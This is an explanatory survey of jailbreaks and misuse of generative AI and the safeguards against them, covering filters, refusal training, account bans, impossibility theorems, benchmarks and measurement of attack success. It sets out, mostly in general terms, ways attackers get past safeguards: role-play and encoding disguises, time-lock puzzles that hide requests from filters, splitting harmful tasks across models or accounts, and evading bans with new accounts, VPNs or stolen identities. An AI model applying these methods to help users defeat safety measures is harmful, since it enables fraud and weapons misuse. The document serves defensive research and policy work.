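# Technical and policy defences against jailbreaks and misuse of generative AI

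## Jailbreaks, misuse and the layers of defence

Generative AI models produce text, images, computer code and other material in response to a request. Most people use them through a hosted service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, where the model runs on computers the developer controls. A model that can explain chemistry to students or find security flaws for engineers to fix could also help someone make a poison or break into a network. Developers therefore use safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures meant to stop misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

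Misuse means use of a model by a person who intends harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, distinguishes malicious use from malfunctions, in which a system makes errors or escapes its operators' control without any user intending harm. Making a model more reliable fixes many malfunctions, but misuse needs a different remedy because the problem is that the model competently does what a user tells it to do.

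Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that the same capability can serve legitimate or harmful ends. A defender who wants to fix a flaw in a program and an intruder who wants to exploit it may type the same request. They differ in who they are and what they have permission to do, but neither is evident from the text.

### How a hosted model answers a request

Developers begin by collecting, cleaning and sorting large amounts of text and other data. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, until the model learns the patterns in that data. Post-training then refines the model's behaviour with worked examples and rewards for good answers. Finally, developers combine the model with other software to make a system. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between the two, with GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as a system that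 combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers can build safeguards into either the model or the system.

When a request arrives, the service checks which account sent it. Software combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and the new request, and passes them to the model. The model generates its answer a word or part of a word at a time, usually picking each one partly at random from the likely continuations. It can therefore refuse a request on one try and answer the same request on the next. The text goes to the user's screen, and the service may keep a record of the exchange.

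### Where a safeguard can act

The earliest defence is to filter the training data. Developers can remove documents on weapons development, for example, so that the model never learns from them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, described the drawbacks in a 2025 review of its members' practice: much dangerous knowledge is also useful in medicine and science, and a user can sometimes supply the missing knowledge in the request.

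Model training comes next. In refusal training, the developer gives the model examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, or rewards it for declining, and may add attack prompts that testers have found. This changes how the model tends to respond, but the knowledge stays in its weights, where a jailbreak may still reach it.

An input filter examines the request, usually with a safety classifier. The classifier may be a second language model trained to sort harmful exchanges from harmless ones, or a low-compute calculation on the main model's internal signals. The filter has little to detect when an attacker splits a project into innocent-looking questions or spreads them over several accounts.

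An output filter examines the answer, often while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off. A disguised question can still produce an undisguised answer, which is the main reason for having both input and output filters. Developers can also screen the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they reply.

Account-level safeguards apply to users rather than single exchanges. A service can verify identities, block countries, reserve some abilities for approved users, and search its records for suspicious patterns, then warn or ban the users involved. In a 2025 brief on biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum noted that people can get past identity checks with stolen identities and past country blocks with a VPN, which hides their location.

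Users also agree to a usage policy, which sets out the developer's rules on what they may do, and a disclaimer may warn them of the limits of a model or an answer. Neither document prevents misuse by itself, but a usage policy gives the developer grounds to close an account. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), central hosting lets a developer monitor usage, enforce its rules and cut off access.

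The law applies to both attackers and developers. Fraud is a crime whether or not it involves a chatbot, and the European Union's AI Act adds duties for companies. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Act's most demanding duties against misuse fall on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. Firms closer to the final product mostly face general requirements on robustness, cybersecurity and risk management.

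Developers combine these layers so that getting past one is not enough for an attacker, a strategy known as defence in depth. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes combinations that span training, deployment and later monitoring. An extra layer adds more protection if it fails on different requests from the others. Two filters trained on the same examples may share a blind spot, and a request that exploits it would pass both. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* also includes pre-deployment testing, which evaluates a model and its safeguards before public release. This testing does not block requests, but it informs decisions about whether to release a model and with which protections.

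Nearly all of these defences depend on the developer running the model. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter it. The downloaded copy has no input filter, output filter or account check unless the user chooses to run one. Clifford observed in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an older guide for policymakers, that users can often disable such measures by changing a few lines of code. The effects of the developer's choices about training data and refusal training remain in the weights, although users can undo the refusals with further training. The licence and the law still apply, but users may ignore them.

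### What counts as a jailbreak

A harmful answer need not come from a jailbreak. Suppose someone asks a model, in plain words, for an email that will trick a bank's customers into giving up their passwords. If the model writes it, nobody has got past anything; the safeguard was absent or did not recognise the request. If the model declines, and the same person then obtains the email by wrapping the request in a role-play or a code, that is a jailbreak. (Misuse can succeed without either. The fraudster might ask for a polite notice about changes to an online banking service, which almost any model would write, and add the false link by hand.)

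Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) build a test on this distinction in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They put each harmful request to a system both plainly and in disguise, and judge the answers by the same standard. Their "resilience gap" is the share of acceptable answers to plain requests minus the share to disguised ones. A system that complies with nearly every harmful request will have a small gap but poor safety, so the gap means little without the score on plain requests.

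Jailbreaks also differ in breadth. A narrow jailbreak unlocks little beyond one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testers set different thresholds for "most". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models by the testing organisation FAR.AI, requires success on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one domain. A claim that a model has no universal jailbreak is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold. Breadth matters so much because serious harm usually takes several steps. Someone who needs help with twenty stages of a project, and has a technique that unlocks one of them, could still be refused at the other nineteen.

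(Breadth is also one ingredient of proposed severity scales for jailbreaks, including a Frontier Model Forum proposal that Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November.)

Most jailbreaks in the research literature come from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The testers may be employees, specialist firms, academics with special access, or members of the public who receive a reward for each flaw they find. Some try a fixed set of known techniques. Others use adaptive attacks, which they design or adjust for the particular defence they are testing, and these may defeat a safeguard that withstands the fixed set. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 review found that many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, to err on the side of caution.

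### Who the attackers are

Curious users probably make up a large share of the people who try jailbreaks, and most of them intend no harm. They still affect security because some publish what they find, and a novice may then need only a few minutes to use a technique that took an expert weeks to discover. Timm and colleagues drew many of their test techniques from forums, chat servers and social media, where enthusiasts trade and improve them.

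Criminals want money and can treat getting past a safeguard as a business expense. Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*. A ban that would stop a curious user takes away only one of a fraud ring's many accounts. But criminals also have easier options, and if a safeguard makes one model too tiresome to use, they may switch to another model or return to older tools.

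Terrorist groups and lone attackers may accept losses that no business would, and a single success could be enough for them. They are more often limited by a lack of skill. A novice who extracts instructions for a weapon may be unable to tell correct steps from wrong ones and needs help throughout the project, so even an imperfect barrier can delay them at many points. States have experts, money and time. They can supply convincing false identities, try to steal a model's weights, or train their own model.

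A claim that a safeguard works is incomplete unless it specifies the attacker. An identity check may deter a petty fraudster who fears arrest but not an intelligence service. A filter that takes a specialist forty hours to beat will stop nearly everyone who lacks a specialist, as long as the specialist doesn't share the method. Timm and colleagues add that an attacker stopped by one model can try another, which limits what any single developer can achieve.

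### Measuring a safeguard

The most common measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of either harmful requests or individual attempts that obtain a harmful answer. These two shares can differ. In a hypothetical test, a tester sends each of 100 harmful requests to a model 18 times, always in the same disguise, and 90 of the 1,800 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per request counts a request as successful if at least one of its 18 attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same independent 5% chance of success, the chance that all 18 fail is 0.95^18, or about 0.40, so the rate per request is about 60%. In general, with a chance *p* per attempt and *K* attempts per request, the rate per request is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

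Both figures are correct. The lower one applies to an attacker who loses the account after one failed try, and the higher one applies to one who can keep trying. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing the two kinds of figure in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, because an attack method can look better simply if its inventors allowed it more tries.

The 60% also depends on the assumption of equal chances. If five of the 100 requests succeeded every time and the other 95 never did, the rates per attempt and per request would both be 5%. If the tester instead used 18 different disguises, each of which unlocked its own separate set of five requests, the rate per attempt would still be 5%, but 90 of the 100 requests would succeed at least once. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes the name "union coverage" for the share of requests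 that at least one tested variant unlocks.

Large tests also generally rely on another language model to judge which answers are harmful, and its mistakes affect the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if the grader recognises 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a true attack success rate of 2% will be measured as 6.7% on average (0.90 × 2% plus 0.05 × 98%). When attacks rarely succeed, most of the measured rate can be grading error.

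An attack success rate needs to be reported with a false positive rate, which measures how often a safeguard blocks or flags harmless requests, because a service that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in July 2026 that it keeps a "safety margin" around its cybersecurity classifiers, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Widening the margin stops more dangerous requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

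Another approach is to measure how much expert time or money it takes to find a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues estimate the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by randomly searching combinations of known techniques. When the search finds none, they can give only a statistical lower bound on the cost. That bound applies only to their search method, and a more skilled attacker might spend less. The estimate also covers only discovery, and once someone publishes a working technique, others can use it at almost no cost.

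None of these quantities measures uplift, which is how much a harmful answer adds to a person's ability beyond the tools they already have. Anthropic illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have given an attacker something new. The same output today would add nothing, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. Uplift also depends on the person, since instructions that greatly improve a novice's chances may add little for an expert.

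### The kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can show which guarantees no safeguard could provide. Laboratory tests measure how often refusal training fails against chosen attacks, and red-team trials measure how long skilled people need to break a filter. Outside evaluators can compare finished models from different companies. Experiments on models with public weights test whether any protection survives in the harder case where the attacker can alter the model.

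The best source on uplift is a trial that compares people attempting a task with a model's help to a group attempting it without the model. Records from live services show what real users try and whom the company catches, but not whom it misses. Studies of usage policies, disclaimers and consent boxes can show what developers forbid and whether users take any notice. Incidents are the only direct evidence of how real attackers got past safeguards, but they are also the hardest to generalise from, because an attack that a safeguard prevented seldom leaves a public trace.

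## Theory: what no safeguard can guarantee

Most mathematical results on jailbreaks are impossibility proofs. Each shows that, under certain assumptions, some kind of safeguard cannot stop every harmful exchange. Several of the proofs assume models or filters quite unlike the ones companies run, and none shows how often real safeguards fail.

### Behaviours that training weakens but does not remove

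Refusal training makes harmful answers rarer. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether rarer is good enough. They treated a language model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P is the model's probability distribution over text, P₋ is a badly behaved part, P₊ is a well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Training makes α small, but a prompt changes the weights because the model continues a text in the way that best fits what came before. Each sentence more typical of P₋ than of P₊ shifts weight towards P₋.

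The theorem requires the two parts to be distinguishable: on average, each further sentence drawn from P₋ must favour P₋ by at least a fixed amount β, measured as a difference in log-probability. The bad part must also stay bad whatever the prompt. Given this, some prompt will bring the model's average behaviour to within a small margin ε of the bad part's, on a scale from −1 to +1. The number of sentences it needs is

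(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The logarithm is a problem for developers because making the bad part much rarer adds little to the number of sentences. Take β = 10 and log 1/α = 20, which are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for the open-weight Llama models. The bad part has a weight of about two in a billion, and with ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences. If further training made the bad part a thousand times rarer, the figure would rise only to about 3.1.

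In another test, a Llama 2 chat model took on the bad behaviour after roughly three sentences. Nobody can extract the real P₋ from a model, so the test used a copy trained to behave badly instead. The behaviours tested were attitudes, such as being disagreeable or hostile to immigration. The result may not extend to correct instructions for a weapon, since a model can sound malicious without knowing how to build one.

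Some measures lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. Standing instructions to behave well lengthen it in proportion to their own length. A model's refusals during a conversation also push weight back towards P₊, so a limit on prompt length could in theory protect the model. Generating *n* answers and keeping the best-behaved adds only (log *n*)/β sentences. The proof does not cover separate filters or methods that steer the model's internal signals as it runs. It also does not apply if α is exactly zero, which developers hope to achieve by removing dangerous material from the training data.

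### Filters weaker than the model

A filter runs on every request, so it has to use less computing power than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that an attacker can exploit this difference. They used time-lock puzzles, which cryptographically seal a message so that opening it takes a chosen number of computing steps. Running more machines in parallel doesn't make this faster, but whoever makes the puzzle has a shortcut for sealing the message quickly. If opening it takes more steps than the filter can perform but fewer than the model can, only the model can read the message.

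Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a source of malicious prompts and a model that responds to them with harmful output, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can distinguish the malicious prompts from the innocent ones. Such a filter could stop the attack only by blocking innocent users as well. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, a standard but unproved assumption in cryptography. Two further theorems cover slower and stronger filters, but assume that the model actively collaborates with the attacker using a secret or public key.

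"There exists a model" is a much weaker statement than "for every model". Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, since it looks for hidden puzzles in its prompts and solves them. They answer that flaws which look artificial in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. There is already some support for this. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes how Fairoze and colleagues used the same gap in computing power to get disguised requests past the filters of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. (The "always" in the headline goes further than the theorem does.)

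Ball and colleagues also proved a result about output filters, which holds even for filters that run longer than the model. It is less relevant to misuse than it sounds. The proof hides the harm behind a puzzle too long for any practical computer to solve, and uses an abstract "harmfulness oracle" to represent the world in which the harm eventually appears. This setup might describe a business plan with unforeseeable consequences, but it does not fit a request for poison instructions, which the user has to be able to read.

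All these theorems concern filters that receive only the text going into and out of the model, so they do not rule out classifiers that read the model's internal signals. A developer could also use as much computing power for the filter as for the model, at least for the most dangerous subjects, although Ball and colleagues object that such a powerful filter would itself need aligning.

### Rules about meaning

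Some rules would be impossible to enforce exactly, even with unlimited computing power. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) cites Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about what a program does for every possible program. No filter can therefore block all harmful programs and pass all harmless ones.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a precise condition for when a filter can block every output a rule forbids and pass every output it permits. If a model can produce any finite string of text, such a filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the rule forbids. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but a ban on programs that would take a harmful action does not. Any filter that blocks all such programs must also block infinitely many permitted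 ones.

A filter that errs on infinitely many outputs may still err very rarely in practice. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed pattern of use, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as desired. It passes a long but finite list of safe outputs and blocks everything else, though no general method exists for drawing up the list. Real models also stop at a maximum length, and for outputs of limited length a perfect filter exists in principle.

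Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that does apply to outputs of limited length. If a user can have the model encode its answer, any innocent-looking text might be an encoded harmful one. A filter that judges each output by its meaning, without knowing which codes the user can reverse, would strictly speaking have to block everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model can carry out any encoding without mistakes and that the filter examines only the output, so it does not cover a filter that considers the request and the answer together.

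One way to avoid this difficulty is to check actions instead of text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on listed actions if it observes everything a program does and can stop each step. If the system can block a money transfer, nobody needs to predict from an agent's code whether it will attempt one. The method does not stop a person from acting on text the model produces.

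### Harm assembled from harmless parts

An attacker can also spread a harmful task across several exchanges so that no single exchange contains anything harmful. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Many of its components also appear in ordinary software, and a user could request them in separate conversations. Even a perfect filter on single exchanges would pass every one, because each answer is permissible.

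The attacker still has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a model that will print the letters of the alphabet has supplied all the parts of any forbidden text, but they are only useful to someone who could already write it. Splitting a task therefore helps an attacker most when the parts are hard to produce and the plan is easy.

An adversary can also split a harmful task between models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but harmless portion of each task to a strong model with safeguards and the easy but harmful portion to a weak model that seldom refused. Their largest test had 300 tasks, each calling for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded on 43%, while neither succeeded on more than about 3% alone, even when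 it worked through the task in parts. The gain depended on which weak model was used. Mistral 7B succeeded on 24% alone and 50% with Opus. GPT-4 graded the results, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but grading errors probably don't explain such large gains. The strong model never gave a harmful answer, so the misuse succeeded without any safeguard failing.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wanted questions on which a strong model would make a real difference. They kept only those that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and less guarded strong models could answer. About 1% of the candidates survived, leaving 50 on biology. When the researchers asked GPT-5 these questions directly, it answered about 1% correctly. The best conventional jailbreak they tried raised this to 19%, and two versions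 of task splitting reached 45% and 51%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused much less, ordinary jailbreaks did slightly better than splitting. The technique thus seems to matter most against the models that are best at refusing. (The questions were multiple-choice, so some of the right answers would have been lucky guesses.)

If the harm is spread over many requests, the defender has to examine them together. Brown and colleagues propose "stateful" defences, which look for patterns in an account's queries over time. Attackers can respond by spreading the queries over several accounts, and no developer can see what a customer does with another developer's model. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) argues that any proper defence against people piecing together forbidden knowledge will also make a model less useful to honest users, because it withholds information that they need too.

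### Repeated tries and bans

A jailbreak that rarely works may be enough for someone who can keep trying it. If each attempt has an independent 0.001 chance of success, the earlier formula for repeated attempts gives a 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. The chance reaches 50% after 693 attempts.

Now suppose that each try also has a 5% chance of ending the account. If *s* is the chance of success per try and *b* the chance of a ban, the chance of succeeding before the ban is

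*s* / (*s* + *b* − *sb*) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 2%.

An attacker with one account has about a 2% chance of succeeding. Opening about 35 accounts raises this to an even chance, since the probability that all of them fail is 0.9804^35, or about one half.

An account lasts just under 20 tries on average, so 35 accounts allow roughly 690 tries, almost exactly what the attacker needed when there were no bans. The bans force the attacker to buy 34 more accounts but leave the jailbreak as effective as before. If the service caught half of all tries instead of 5%, the attacker would need about 347 accounts for an even chance of success. The protection therefore depends on the price of a new account, which in turn depends on identity checks and on whether the service can recognise a returning customer.

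As with the attack success rates discussed earlier, these results change if some requests are much harder to unlock than others.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured this variation in small open-weight models by sending randomly altered versions of the same harmful requests. A formula that allows some requests to be easier than others, fitted on up to 100 versions of each request, predicted the results for 10,000 versions. Its estimates of the share of requests that had not yet succeeded were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2, against 1.7 to 1.9 for an earlier formula. The findings on how success rises with the number of versions tried are more reliable than the success rates themselves, because when people checked a sample of the answers that the main automated judge had flagged for one model, they found only 14% of them harmful.

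Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, and then the public sends billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's behaviour in deployment from these much smaller tests. For each request, they calculated the probability *p* of obtaining a harmful answer, usually from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. A request that never obtains a harmful answer in testing may still have a *p* of one in ten thousand.

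Much of the danger comes from the few worst requests. The researchers converted each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and found that the score of the worst request among *n* rises roughly in a straight line with log *n*, so they could draw a line through the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. In trials with Claude models and 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. That is crude, but it can distinguish a one-in-a-million problem from a one-in-a-thousand problem before release. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

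They also forecast the chance that at least one of *n* requests obtains a harmful answer, which is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − *p*) terms. This chance can be high even if no single request is likely to succeed. The forecasts' main weakness is the assumption that future requests will resemble the test requests. An attacker who studies the model and changes approach breaks that assumption, so the method is better suited to predicting the background level of misuse than the success of a determined attacker.

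### Layers that fail together

The case for defence in depth is that each added layer reduces the share of harmful requests that get past all of them. If three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests, and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which ten layers of this quality, if entirely independent, bring the chance of failure down to one in ten billion.

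Even a small overlap in what the layers miss greatly raises the combined miss rate. Suppose each of the three layers still misses 10% of harmful requests, but 1% of requests get past all of them for the same reason. The combined miss rate is then about 1.1%, more than ten times the 0.1% expected if the layers failed independently. A fourth layer with the same blind spot would reduce it only to 1.0%, while one that missed 10% of requests but did not share the blind spot would reduce it to about 0.1%.

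Layers are likely to miss the same attacks when one company builds them all from similar models and data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software that AI systems write, protect and test, argues that defence in depth relies on independence. It reports that the errors of different models grow more correlated as the models become more capable. Attackers also do not choose requests at random. Once they find the 1% that passes every layer, they will send little else. A developer should therefore run the same attacks against the whole stack and count what gets through, instead of testing each layer separately and multiplying the failure rates.

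### Costly and detectable

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes perhaps the most sweeping impossibility claim, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The paper extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. The proof does not help attackers find a prompt that works, so defenders can still make the search harder. When NIST announced the work in June 2026, Vassilev described the goal as making new exploits cost more than attackers can afford, through constant red teaming, regular updates and quick recovery.

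Glukhov and colleagues had already argued something similar in 2023. They wanted developers to treat harmful output as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, rather than as a classification problem that a better model will solve. Computer security has always had to work without perfect protection. Similarly, burglars can open any safe given enough time, and manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they resist.

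On this view, a safeguard needs a target error rate for a particular attacker, because a low average error rate can be misleading. In an example from Amer and colleagues, one use in a million comes from an attacker, and a tenth of those uses get a harmful answer past the filter. A billion uses then yield about 100 harmful answers, however well the filter performs for everyone else. They recommend writing rules as tolerated error rates for a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker.

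*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might estimate the time an attacker would need. Its hypothetical developer pays a red team to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests and records how many each tester has obtained over time. When the service would have banned a tester, the tester keeps the account, but the time needed to replace it is added to their total. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get round the identity checks. If a new account took three hours, for example, the 34 replacements in the earlier calculation would add about 100 hours.

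The developer then compares the total delay with estimates of how long would-be attackers persist and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work. This comparison gives the risk that the assistant adds, relative to a world without it. The estimates of persistence and success come largely from surveys of experts, which makes them the weakest part of the argument. The example also considers only novices with less than $30,000 to spend, so a low result would be little evidence that the risk from a state attacker is low.

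The effort needed to misuse a model can also fall after release, since attackers can reuse published jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, pay for reports of new jailbreaks, buy cheap ones on the black market and update the safeguards every day. If the estimated risk still approaches the limit, the developer has about a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access to the model.

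## Laboratory tests of models trained to refuse

Refusal training is the easiest safeguard to test because a researcher needs only a list of harmful requests and access to the model. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues suggests that this training makes harmful answers rarer without removing the underlying behaviour. Laboratory tests can measure how often a model gives such answers, and how much that changes when someone deliberately tries to get them.

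### How developers train a model to refuse

A newly pre-trained model continues text and has little tendency to refuse anything. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect requests with suitable answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more likely. In preference training, which follows, the model generates two or more answers to the same request, and a reviewer, who can be a person or another AI model, picks the best. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which predicts the answers reviewers would prefer, and then uses reinforcement learning to shift the main model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the reviewers' choices.

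In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on jailbreaks that testers have collected, each paired with a refusal. This seems to work well against the disguises it covers. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried 100 harmful requests on several models, with up to five attempts at each. GPT-4o answered 7 of them when asked plainly, but none when the request used any of three well-known role-play personas. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 5 plain requests and at most 1 with any one persona. The personas lowered the attacker's success rate, probably because developers had trained against them. Less familiar disguises worked far better. One that hid the request inside a structured format got answers to 98 of the 100 requests from GPT-4o and 60 from Claude Sonnet 4, with up to 36 attempts at each.

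OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches a model the rules themselves as well as examples of following them. The developer attaches the relevant written policy to a request and has a reasoning model consult it before answering. Another model, which also has the policy, discards unsafe answers. The developer then removes the policy from the request and trains the model on the request, the reasoning that referred to the policy, and the answer. This teaches the model to recall the rules unprompted, and reinforcement learning refines the behaviour. The paper reports greater robustness to jailbreaks and fewer excessive refusals. Some unsafe behaviour remains, which *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes to the base model.

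A model trained this way must still either answer or refuse, which is awkward for dual-use requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic material but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding version that asked for the same details.

Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is to train for safe answers instead of correct refusals. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something safer. During reinforcement learning, each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

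*r* = *h* × *s*.

A response that gives working instructions for a weapon gets a reward of 0, because its safety score, *s*, is 0. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a refusal with useful suggestions scores 1 and 0.6. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to include useful suggestions when it refuses.

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method gave safer answers to dual-use prompts. Its answers to openly malicious prompts were about as safe overall, but slightly less safe when the prompts were about crime and other wrongdoing. GPT-5 also did better than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways. On 620 prompts related to biological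 risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The prompts came mainly from ordinary use, so these results are weak evidence of how safe the models are against determined attackers.

Some methods work on the model's internal signals. Zou and colleagues introduced one called circuit breakers in 2024. The developer records the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless text, then trains the model further to move its activity on harmful text away from the original pattern while keeping its activity on harmless text unchanged. If a jailbreak gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the answer should break down into nonsense. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and adjust the signals while the model is writing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this to keep a model's refusals but steer them towards explanations and constructive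 alternatives.

### Why trained refusals fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations of why jailbreaks work that researchers still use. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that sets safety against the other two aims. An instruction about the form of an answer may be harmless in itself but rule out the phrases the model normally uses to refuse. Once the model has started to comply, its pre-training makes it unlikely to reverse suddenly.

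The other explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than capability training. A model learns many languages, codes and formats during pre-training, but its refusal examples are mostly in ordinary prose. It may therefore be able to interpret a request in an unusual encoding without having learned to refuse such requests.

Wei and colleagues tested the explanations by altering individual features of their attacks. When they changed instructions that discouraged refusals to encourage them instead, GPT-4 gave no harmful answers. This suggests that the attack had worked because of the instructions' content, not because extra instructions confused the model. Attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 based on the two explanations succeeded on more than 96% of the test requests, including all 32 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming work. Any answer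 on the forbidden topic counted as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

Researchers have concluded that larger models would not solve the problem of jailbreaks, because scaling up does not resolve the conflict between a model's training objectives and gives the model more abilities that safety training may fail to cover. Attackers can also combine techniques. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that disguises which fail individually may succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in the training data.

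### How a benchmark produces a score

A fixed benchmark consists of a list of harmful requests, usually a set of attacks that disguise them, and a judge that decides whether each answer is harmful. HarmBench, released in 2024, has 510 harmful behaviours, and its creators tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, according to Niloy and Rahaman (2026) in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*. Its judge is a classifier trained to recognise harmful answers rather than count every answer that isn't a refusal. StrongREJECT, from the same year, scores how specific and convincing an answer is. Its creators found that many published attacks produced answers that complied in form but were poor in quality, according to Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*.

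The number of attempts allowed for each request affects some models' scores much more than others'. Luo and Han sent plain harmful requests and counted a request as answered if any attempt succeeded. Vicuna, an older open-weight model, answered 58% of the requests within 5 attempts and 98% within 80. GPT-4o's rate rose only from 7% to 11%. If every attempt on GPT-4o had the same independent chance of success, its rate would have reached about 69%. Its refusals must therefore depend much more on the request than on luck, so repeating a plain request gains an attacker little. To compare attacks fairly, Luo and Han gave every attack in a group the same number of queries.

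### How the judge changes the result

Niloy and Rahaman sent 250 attack prompts to each of seven small open-weight models and graded the answers in two ways. The simpler judge looked for stock refusal phrases and counted nearly every answer without one as a success. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B was the most vulnerable of the seven, with an attack success rate of 40.8%, compared with 16.8% for the older Llama 3 8B. The second judge, a language model that assessed the content of the answers, put Llama 3.1's rate at 18.4% and Llama 3's at 17.2%, which made Llama 3.1 the second most robust. Much of the gap between the two models under the simpler judge arose because it recognised refusal phrases only with straight apostrophes, and at least 49 of Llama 3.1's supposed jailbreaks were refusals with curly ones.

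The content judge may overstate harm. It rated 62.3% of answers to obfuscated requests as harmful or partly harmful, but only 7.1% as fully harmful. Niloy and Rahaman have not yet validated it against human judgments, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

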